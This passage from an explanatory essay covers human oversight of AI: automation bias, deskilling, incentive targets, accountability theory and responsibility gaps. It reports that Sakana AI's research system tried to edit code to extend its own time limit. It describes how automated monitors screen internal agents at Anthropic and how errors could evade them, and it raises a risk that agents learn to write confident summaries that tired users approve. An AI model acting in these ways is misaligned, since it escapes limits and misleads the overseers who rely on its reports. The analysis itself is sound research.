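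This was not unreasonable, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the doctor is right in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2 percent of cases, and only the AI is right in 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2 percent. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right six times out of seven. A doctor who believes these figures should usually defer to the AI, even after forming an opinion first.

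The number of disagreements would have been a better clue than any single disagreement. On the same assumptions, the doctor and the AI should disagree in about 22 percent of cases. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree whenever the doctor is right, which is about 80 percent of the time. With a working system, only about one in 5,000 sets of ten cases would contain eight or more disagreements by chance. Few people keep such a count, but software could do it if it recorded the doctor's opinion before showing the AI's. Asking people to judge first may therefore be more useful for detecting a broken system than for protecting individual decisions.

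Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the doctor and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. In the first of the four sets, which differed in the AI's reliability, the AI alone would have been right more often than the pair. In the other three, the doctors' answers were better without the AI than with it.

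The experiment used a laptop rather than real patients, and the system got worse much faster than most real ones would. The sets always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it hard to tell what caused the poor results in the last set. The researchers still have good reason to recommend that hospitals and developers monitor a system across many patients, because a doctor seeing one patient at a time would find it hard to notice a gradual decline.

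Adding a second reviewer may help little if both reviewers see the same recommendation, because they may miss the same errors. If each independently caught half of the errors, together they would catch three quarters. But in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulation made about as many automation errors as people working alone. A second reviewer would be closer to independent if they recorded an opinion without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's answer.

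Another remedy is to plant known errors among a system's outputs and see whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Research on visual search gives some support for planting errors. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people detect rare ones. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays. A hotline county could not safely plant false scores in live cases, but it could use closed cases in regular exercises.

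### Watching a system that rarely fails

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor monitors. Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators with the parts the designers could not automate. An operator who used to run a chemical plant now mostly monitors it, and has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest and the operator has had little recent practice.

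Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens, so telling an overseer to concentrate is unlikely to help much. This is a failure of self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, although the person may be trying hard. They give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

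Giving people back some of the work may help more. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation. People who briefly did an automated task by hand were better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI agents similarly rotate between assisted and unassisted work, with enforced breaks and shifts. Their position paper doesn't test these measures.

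Checking can also be tedious when there is too much to do. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI system had graded students' answers. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers across two exercises, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for points the AI had awarded wrongly because of a known weakness, or making sure that borderline students got a fair grade.

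The participants wanted to know exactly what their responsibilities were, to understand how the AI reached its grades, to contribute something meaningful, and to discuss cases with colleagues. Faas and colleagues connected these wishes to research on what makes work satisfying, such as variety, control over one's work and tolerable demands. They drew up twelve considerations for designing an overseer's screen. The workshops ended with designs on paper, so they are better evidence of what overseers want than of what would help them catch errors.

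An employer can cut the workload by having software select which outputs a person reviews. Sterz and colleagues suggest this for hiring, where a tool could set aside applications that the system had clearly assessed fairly. The reviewer then has more time for each remaining case but won't see any errors in the cases set aside, so someone needs to check a random sample of them.

### Losing the skill to disagree

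Bainbridge's second irony is that an operator who only monitors a task gradually becomes less able to take it over, because people stay good at a task by doing it. The first generation of monitors may manage because they learned the work before automation, but their successors may never learn it. The Allegheny County call workers who resisted faulty scores belonged to that first generation.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known measurement of such a loss in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors continued to perform some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three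 months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But other things may have changed besides skill. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found unaided in the first period. Such systems have generally raised detection in other trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time. The study is a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it is weaker evidence that three months of AI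 made experienced doctors worse.

A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence about people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant scored about 50 percent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without one. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill someone needs to oversee AI-written code. The quiz came soon after a short task, so it can't show what happens over years of practice.

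Using AI does not always weaken skill. The customer support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied still worked faster when their AI assistant was down than they had before they got it. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could read, adapt and remember. A tool that draws a box around an adenoma may teach a doctor less about finding one. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

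Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Airlines have faced this problem for longer, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, sixteen airline pilots could still handle the controls fairly well after years of relying on automation, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that practice should include such thinking skills, which seem to fade more easily than manual ones. For a hotline team, that would mean discussing some closed cases without any score and then comparing its decisions with what happened to the children, rather than only filling in the form by hand.

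### Targets for agreeing with an algorithm

An overseer may have the facts and the skill but lose their job for using them. Former employees and a lawsuit allege that overseers of nH Predict faced this risk. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. The company behind it, naviHealth, worked for several insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the privately managed form of public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest such insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

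In March 2023, the American health news outlet STAT described how an insurer had used the algorithm's estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted she would be ready to leave a nursing home after 16.6 days. On the 17th day, the insurer stopped paying, although her medical notes showed she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. On appeal, a federal judge found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her for the further care.

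According to internal documents and former employees cited by STAT in November 2023, the naviHealth staff who followed patients' progress had to keep nursing home stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's estimate, and managers narrowed this to 1 percent in 2023. On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1 percent is about four hours. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If managers applied the target to an employee's average instead of each patient, one patient could stay longer, but only if others left earlier.

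The same month, families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and knew it was wrong 90 percent of the time. They base that figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show that 90 percent of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says the tool only helps staff and families to plan care, and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

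In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The insurer's plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions and did not mention AI. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The subcommittee took the figures from the insurer's records, but no one can tell from them how much of the increase was due to the algorithm or the targets.

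If STAT's account is right, the condition of fitting intentions failed because the target gave staff an intention that didn't fit their role, not because they lacked ability. They could still recommend a longer stay, although they could lose their jobs for doing so. A careful employee who saw that a patient could not yet go home would have looked like a poor performer. The company would also have had trouble learning whether the algorithm was accurate, because staff who keep stays close to an estimate make the estimate look right.

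Overseers may also have incentives to agree with a system, and these are often not obvious. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may accept outputs they know are wrong. They also describe a manager who has to find the best candidates for a job and check that the hiring software is fair. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people whom the software ranks lower. Mitchell and colleagues would give oversight to someone who doesn't benefit when an output is approved, and would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

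In another flight simulation in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than people who did not expect to justify anything. Expecting to justify other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. An employer who wants independent judgement should therefore hold overseers accountable for whether they were right, not for how often they agreed with the system.

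To do that, the employer has to audit agreements as well as overrides. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong. The overseer makes 50 overrides, of which 20 correct an error and 30 replace a correct output with a wrong one. An auditor who reviews only the overrides will find the 30 bad ones and conclude that staff should override less. The 40 system errors that the overseer missed are among the 950 agreements. A random tenth of the agreements, 95 cases, would contain about four of these errors, enough to suggest that the overseer misses more errors than they catch. This works only if the auditor can tell which outputs were wrong, which in child protection may take years or be impossible.

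### More decisions than anyone can read

The overseers described so far reviewed one output at a time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a request. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies design agents pushes people out of the oversight role. The user has to approve risky actions, follow the agent's plan and notice which tools it uses. Most requests for approval are harmless, and they keep coming until the user clicks without reading, which developers call approval fatigue.

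Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument by claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more work people delegate, the less they know about it and the worse they become at checking it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. The evidence for their argument is uneven, ranging from established research on automation to developers' accounts of their own boredom and early studies of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not as something anyone has observed in full.

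A search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person may not understand. Mitchell and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Better explanations and logs would help, but a person has to read them with the same limited attention, and an agent's account of what it did can be wrong.

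Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar view in *The Oversight Fallacy* after observing a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. They argue that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. As an example of what a user could miss, they cite tests of Sakana AI's automated research system. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished results would not know about this attempt.

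Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build agents should share responsibility for oversight with users. These companies should provide practical controls and guidance so that users can restrict what an agent may do before it starts. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want agents to work within set limits and then present a logical unit of work for review, instead of asking about every step. Both approaches save attention for decisions that need it. But they also require someone to predict which actions will be dangerous, which is hard to do, as the example of an agent extending its own time limit shows.

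Agents inside AI companies already take too many actions for people to review each one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how well the company oversees its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Reviewing each decision for one second would have taken about 1,700 people working full time.

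Software therefore does nearly all of the checking. One monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second checks records of completed work and flags around 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. With so few cases, reviewers could spend hours on each, which removes the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. But they see only the cases that the monitors rank as most urgent, so they can't use their judgement to correct errors that the monitors don't detect.

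People could look for such errors in a random sample of unflagged work, but the sample would have to be large. If reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen decisions and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of decisions were bad. With a billion decisions a month, 1 percent is ten million. To show with the same confidence that bad decisions were rarer than one in 47,000, they would have to check about 141,000 and find nothing wrong. Testing the monitors with planted problems would take less work, but it would only test them on the kinds of problem that somebody had thought to plant.

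## Why a person must answer for the decision

Reviewers who see about 50 flagged records a week can do little about errors in a billion other decisions, but an organisation might still need them to answer for decisions that harm someone. The person harmed may want to know why it happened and who will put it right, and a more accurate system doesn't provide either answer. This reason for having reviewers could apply even if they never improve a decision, so it doesn't depend on the results about overrides. It also needs testing, because putting someone's name on a decision is easy and may achieve nothing.

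### An actor, a forum and consequences

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as an actor's obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a court. Bovens compares the word "accountability" to "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and his definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which the word often means little more than good behaviour.

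In the hotline case, suppose the team closes the call at noon, the new adult injures the child three days later, and the child's aunt complains to an ombudsman. The supervisor has to explain what the team knew and why it closed the call. The ombudsman can ask why the team relied on a score calculated before the household changed, and judge whether that was reasonable. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but a critical report may lead the county council to discipline the supervisor. Bovens counts this as accountability, because the consequences don't have to come from the forum.

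Some similar arrangements don't meet the definition. If the county publishes the tool's weights, it gives a forum useful information, but nobody has to answer the forum's questions. If it asks parents to comment before it buys the tool, it is consulting them, not accounting for what it did. The possibility of consequences also matters, because without it the supervisor could offer whatever explanation was convenient.

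The supervisor may have to answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes". A court would ask whether closing the call was lawful, a professional body whether it was competent, and the council why the county had failed to protect a child now in the news. The council could be appalled by a decision that the court found lawful.

A forum may have the reverse difficulty, the "problem of many hands". The call taker wrote the notes, a supplier built the tool, an official chose what it would predict, and the team made the decision. Bovens writes that the forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member, or each person according to what they contributed. He considers the last the fairest, but it requires the forum to work out who did what.

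### Causing, paying, being to blame and answering

Several people could be "responsible" for the child's injury in different senses. The new adult caused it, and the call taker contributed if they left the new adult out of the notes. A person can contribute to a harm without doing anything wrong. Being liable means having to pay or accept a legal penalty, and a county may be liable for its staff's mistake even if its director never heard of the case. Blame requires fault, so the supervisor is to blame if they knew about the new adult and closed the call so they could go to lunch, but not if nobody told them and they had no reason to ask.

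A person is answerable for a decision when others are entitled to demand their reasons for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish this from both blame and liability. The supervisor has to answer for the closed call even if they did nothing wrong, and their answer helps others judge whether to blame them. They may justify the decision by showing that it was right, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but explaining why blame would be unfair. They may also show that the matter fell outside their duties, or that the decision made no difference to the injury. If none of this is true, they can still apologise. The family is entitled to an answer even if the tool is too complicated for the supervisor to explain.

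### What a penalty in the objective leaves out

Engineers could try to build some of this into the tool, for example by counting each endangered child with a low predicted risk as 50 ordinary errors. The refitted model would give many families higher scores, and teams would probably close fewer dangerous calls. This might protect more children than any number of complaints would.

But the penalty is only a number that engineers add to a total over hundreds of thousands of past reports. The injured child's mother gets no reasons from it and can't question it, and it puts nobody under an obligation to her. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, and a formal objective doesn't create that relation, however well its designers choose the penalties.

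Accountability is a better candidate for something "not encodable in principle" than tacit knowledge or a sense of the situation. But the argument is narrow, because it doesn't show that a person must take part in every decision, or that whoever takes part must answer for it. The county's director could answer for a fully automatic hotline, much as a railway's managers answer for automatic signals.

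### Could a company, an insurer or the system answer?

A company or a county can be liable without any person having made the decision. Bovens accepts organisations as actors, and notes that most Western countries allow some form of corporate liability. The forum can then hold the organisation to account without finding a guilty individual. But an organisation can give reasons only through its people, and they need to know how the tool works and why the organisation relied on it. Without such people, the county could compensate the family but couldn't explain the decision to them.

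Those people may also work for different organisations. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that accountability suffers if the public can demand answers from the officials who use a system but not from others with equally important responsibilities. The hotline supervisor may know why the team trusted a score of 4, but only the supplier knows why the tool produced it.

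A different reply is that victims mainly need compensation. Under strict liability, someone pays for a harm whether or not they were at fault, and insurance can spread the cost. The victim then doesn't have to prove who made the mistake. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer that workers developed after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the illness, so in 2006 the country's highest court made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for.

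In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) warn against "legal solutionism", the expectation that such rules will solve the whole problem. A rich company may find it cheaper to pay than to improve its system, and it may pay nothing for risky behaviour that has not yet caused provable harm. Compensation schemes are still valuable, but the family doesn't learn from them why the team closed the call. A county could provide both compensation and an explanation.

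The most difficult reply is that future systems might give the reasons themselves. A language model can already explain a recommendation and answer questions about it. In two surveys of 200 people each, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people expected both human and AI agents in bail cases to justify their decisions. So a system might meet the first parts of Bovens's model, if the reasons it gave were the real ones.

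It is harder to make an AI system face consequences. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes proposals to treat AI systems as responsible, along with the objection that punishing something that can't suffer is meaningless. Developers can retrain a system or switch it off, but this resembles repairing a faulty brake, which loses nothing by being repaired. A future system might be able to answer for itself if it had something of its own to lose and the law gave it duties to the people it affected. People would have to give it a new social position, which goes beyond improving its objective.

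### Harms that leave nobody to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning during use may do things that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) observes that no proposed solution to the moral side of the problem has won general agreement.

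The hotline tool doesn't fit this description, because its weights don't change after the designers set them. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that responsibility gaps can arise without learning. Bureaucracies have long produced bad outcomes from many small contributions, none of which deserved much blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, each of which could occur at the hotline.

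| Gap | What is missing | Example from the hotline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The call taker, the supplier and the supervisor each made a small, excusable mistake |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to one another | The supervisor can't tell a colleague why the score was low enough to rely on |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | The supplier keeps the tool's design secret, so the county can't explain it to the council |
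| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | An engineer believes that making the predictions accurate is the whole job |

The public accountability gap has grown partly because different people now exercise discretion. Caseworkers who met families used to make most of the choices. Programmers who turn the law into software and analysts who select the data now make many of them, often as employees of a private company, and a parent who can find the caseworker probably can't find the analyst.

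Making algorithms easier to explain would close only part of these gaps. Experts may understand an accident months later even though nobody could have predicted it. A person can also be to blame without being able to explain the system, as in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who think they exist but need not worry us, and those who worry, some of whom think that nobody can fill them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended the second position in 2016. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept similar failures from intelligent machines if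 the risk were as low as technology allowed and nobody bore an unfair share of it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that leaving it to engineers would let experts decide how much risk other people should bear. The objection is strong for new kinds of agent but weaker for a simple risk score. A county could already require its supplier to check for false zeros and tell staff what the inputs leave out, and if the supplier failed to, there would be somebody to blame.

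Nyholm and Lang, writing about medical AI, propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A hospital's director could do this by investigating a wrong diagnosis and apologising to the patient. This would often be better than silence, but the companies with the most control over a system may be the least willing to volunteer.

### Tracking and tracing

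Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers should prevent such gaps by keeping systems under "meaningful human control". They set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. We can test this by asking whether the arrangement would behave differently if those reasons were different. The county's reason for visiting is that a child may be in danger now. When the new adult moves in, the tool's score stays at 4, so the tool alone does not track that reason. A team that uses the tool but also hears about the call can track it.

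The second condition, tracing, requires that for each relevant action of the system, at least one person knows enough about what the system can and can't do. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. A supervisor who knows the tool's inputs and has time to read the notes could meet this condition. If the supervisor can't meet it because they have to sign 60 forms before noon, the county would have to find someone else who meets it, perhaps the manager who set the workload.

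Neither condition for meaningful human control requires a person in the loop. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a self-driving car could be under such control without supervision if it kept to a dedicated lane with readable signs. But a car can respond well to every immediate reason to brake or merge and still fail to follow its owner's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

The first condition is hard to apply because it is unclear which reasons count as "relevant". The parents want privacy, the council wants to avoid a scandal, and the child may want something else. As Baum and colleagues note, the original framework leaves open which reasons of which people a system should track. A county would have to decide this before it could tell whether its hotline met the condition.

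### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite failure occurs when somebody takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the company that made it.

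Chiodo and colleagues discuss a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, instructed to keep her hands above it and her foot above the brake without touching either. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its designers had not programmed it to recognise people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It classified the pedestrian variously as another vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact. It warned the employee with 0.2 seconds left, about as long as a person takes to react.

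The operator had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, for most of the six seconds before the crash, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled privately with members of the victim's family. Chiodo and colleagues object that the law made a scapegoat of the operator. She may well have been at fault, since someone watching the road might have braked in time. But the company had chosen to rely on a person watching a car for hours when it rarely needed help, and people are known to be bad at that. A forum looking for someone who understood the system's limits and could act on them would also have questioned Uber's managers.

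A county could treat its supervisor in the same way. If it allowed two minutes for each case, the supervisor would have little chance to find a mistake, but their signature would make them the easiest person to blame. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to organisations using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how little it harms the environment. They also cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results. The person in the loop may therefore protect both the supplier, which can advertise human review, and the agency, which has someone to blame.

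Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human supervisor has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. The answers would show if the supervisor's review changes nothing, but they would not by themselves show that a supervisor who does change decisions has a fair chance to make them well.

### What the arrangement leaves a person to answer for

Chiodo and colleagues offer a formal way to check what a person could have changed. They use the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. It is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question is a "real query" only if the answer can affect which final results are possible. Being able to stop the machine with no result doesn't count. This gives three main arrangements, which they illustrate with software that plans a driver's route.

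| Arrangement | Real queries | Route planner | What the driver can answer for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None | Offers one route to accept or reject | Failing to reject a bad route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Offers several routes to choose from | The choice among them |
| Involved interaction | More than one | Consults the driver throughout about times, stops and kinds of road | Each of the answers |

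The Uber operator's job was trivial monitoring in this sense, because she could brake or take the wheel but could not influence how the system classified the pedestrian. The hotline team has an endpoint action, since it sees the score and can then choose any lawful outcome.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where possible, because the machine's questions reveal something about what it is doing and let people bring in their values. But the more often the person and the machine take turns, the harder it becomes to tell which contribution led to a bad result. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility.

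They argue for the trade-off without proving it, and good records would make it less severe. Suppose the hotline's software asked the supervisor 20 yes-or-no questions before it recommended anything. In theory, one long list at the end could replace the questions, but it might need 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries. If a child later came to harm, the county could rerun the software with one of the 20 answers changed and see whether the recommendation changed. This would work less well if the changed answer would have led to different later questions, because nobody would know how the supervisor would have answered them.

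The classification also depends only on what a person's answer could change, so a team that had followed the score in every case for ten years would still have an endpoint action. Stopping the machine can also do harm, since the family may get no visit if the supervisor refuses to sign and nobody acts by noon. A real query is therefore a minimum requirement. If no answer could have made any difference, the supervisor has almost nothing to answer for. Even when an answer could have made a difference, the supervisor may have lacked the knowledge or time that effective oversight requires.

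### How blame changes decisions

Accountability seems to change decisions, though not always for the better, even if its supporters often expect it to make people more careful. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky who could already see each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, a new policy began recommending that they not demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating the risk stayed the same, so if judges cared only about the information, the recommendations should have made no difference.

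Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which received no such recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent. The policy also required judges to consider the risk, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the other 20 percent or so, the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

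A second check covered people facing minor charges who had none of the listed risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the prediction added almost no information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that some of the blame for a mistake then goes to whoever designed the recommendation. In an invented example from the hotline, a closed call has a 2 percent chance of ending in serious harm, for which the supervisor would receive 100 points of blame. Sending an investigator means 1 point of trouble for the supervisor. The expected blame from closing the call is 2 points, so the supervisor investigates. If the county officially recommends closing the call, the blame for serious harm might fall to 40 points and the expected blame to 0.8, so the supervisor closes it, even though the danger to the child is the same.

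The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have read the recommendations as a statement of what the state wanted, and changed their view of when bail was appropriate. Either way, more lenient bail is not necessarily worse, because it may have spared many people a needless stay in jail.

Elections put pressure on judges to detain defendants, which may be why the judges Angelova and colleagues studied more often followed advice to detain just before a vote. Voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but nobody can show them that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. People who must answer for their decisions therefore have a reason to make more of the mistakes that those judging them cannot see.

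The hotline has a similar imbalance. An injured child may make the news, while a family that had a needless visit will probably keep quiet. A supervisor who worries about the news may send investigators too often, except when a low score would protect them from blame for closing the call. To judge supervisors' reasoning separately from their luck, the county could ask them to explain their decisions on a random sample of closed and investigated calls before anyone knows how the cases turned out.

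### Answering for what an agent does

An AI agent makes too many small decisions for a person to answer for each one in the usual way. Baum and colleagues imagine a university researcher whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full diary. But over a week, the people it turns away are mostly students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The researcher would not have approved of this pattern, but could not have seen it from any single refusal.

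They propose "anticipatory oversight", in which the person does much of the work before the agent acts. The researcher writes a "normative agenda" that covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must ask. She then lets the agent work, reviews its actions over a longer period and revises the agenda. After the first week she might add that students take priority over journalists. She still intervenes in individual cases, but mainly when one of her conditions requires it.

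The researcher answers for what she delegated, even if she did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the harm. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability". The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can't answer for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply, following earlier work by Kiener, that the researcher had an earlier opportunity, when she decided what precautions to take. If the agent sends a confidential draft to the wrong person and nobody could have predicted it, she owes the draft's author an account of those precautions. Whether she also deserves blame depends on how good the precautions were.

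Who else must answer depends on what failed. If the researcher wrote a careless agenda or never inspected the agent's work, the fault is hers. If she did both properly and the agent ignored the agenda, the agent's provider must also answer. Both may have to answer fully for the same harm, because one party's duty to explain doesn't reduce another's. This gives the researcher some protection from becoming a crumple zone, but only if the provider responds, and a large company may find it easy to ignore a researcher's questions.

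The account fills the gap in answerability more convincingly than the gap in blame. Matthias worried that nobody would deserve blame for some harms, and this can still be true of the confidential draft. Baum and colleagues also leave it to other rules to decide who should pay. They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, because an organisation could produce the paperwork without changing how the agent behaves. They conclude that nobody should deploy an agent if its designers can't make its behaviour follow the agenda or can't let the person inspect it properly.

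Their theory covers one person who delegates work to one or more agents. They say it would need further development to cover several people who share oversight, or an institution that delegates. A county hotline involves both. If the county used an agent to summarise calls, the council, the managers and the supervisor might each write part of the agent's agenda. If the agent then left a new adult out of a summary, they would first have to work out whose part had failed.

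In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein doubts that human oversight achieves any of its usual aims. He argues that studies consistently find no improvement in performance, that an overseer can't bring automation under human agency, and that oversight improperly places responsibility on people. "Consistently" seems too strong, because Allegheny's call workers made up for some of the faulty scores and people sometimes improve on a weaker system. His doubt about accountability is harder to answer, because an employer usually decides how much time, information and authority the overseer gets.

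Goldenfein distinguishes overseers by whether the law treats them as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a "supply chain input". Each role gives the overseer a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation. The hotline supervisor resembles a final decision-maker, and the Uber operator resembles a system operator. In his view, organisations use these arrangements to balance efficiency, regulatory compliance and the distribution of liability. This would explain why organisations still favour oversight even where it doesn't improve decisions.

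An overseer who serves such purposes can still be useful to the people a decision affects, but the employer has little reason to ensure this. It matters to the injured child's family whether they can question the managers who set the supervisor's workload and the company that supplied the tool, as well as the supervisor who signed the form.

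## What the law asks of the human decision-maker

The law partly determines whether the child's family can question those managers. European, British and American rules now require a person to take part in some automated decisions. The rules differ on what that person must be able to do and on what the people affected can demand afterwards.

### Duties for the supplier and the user

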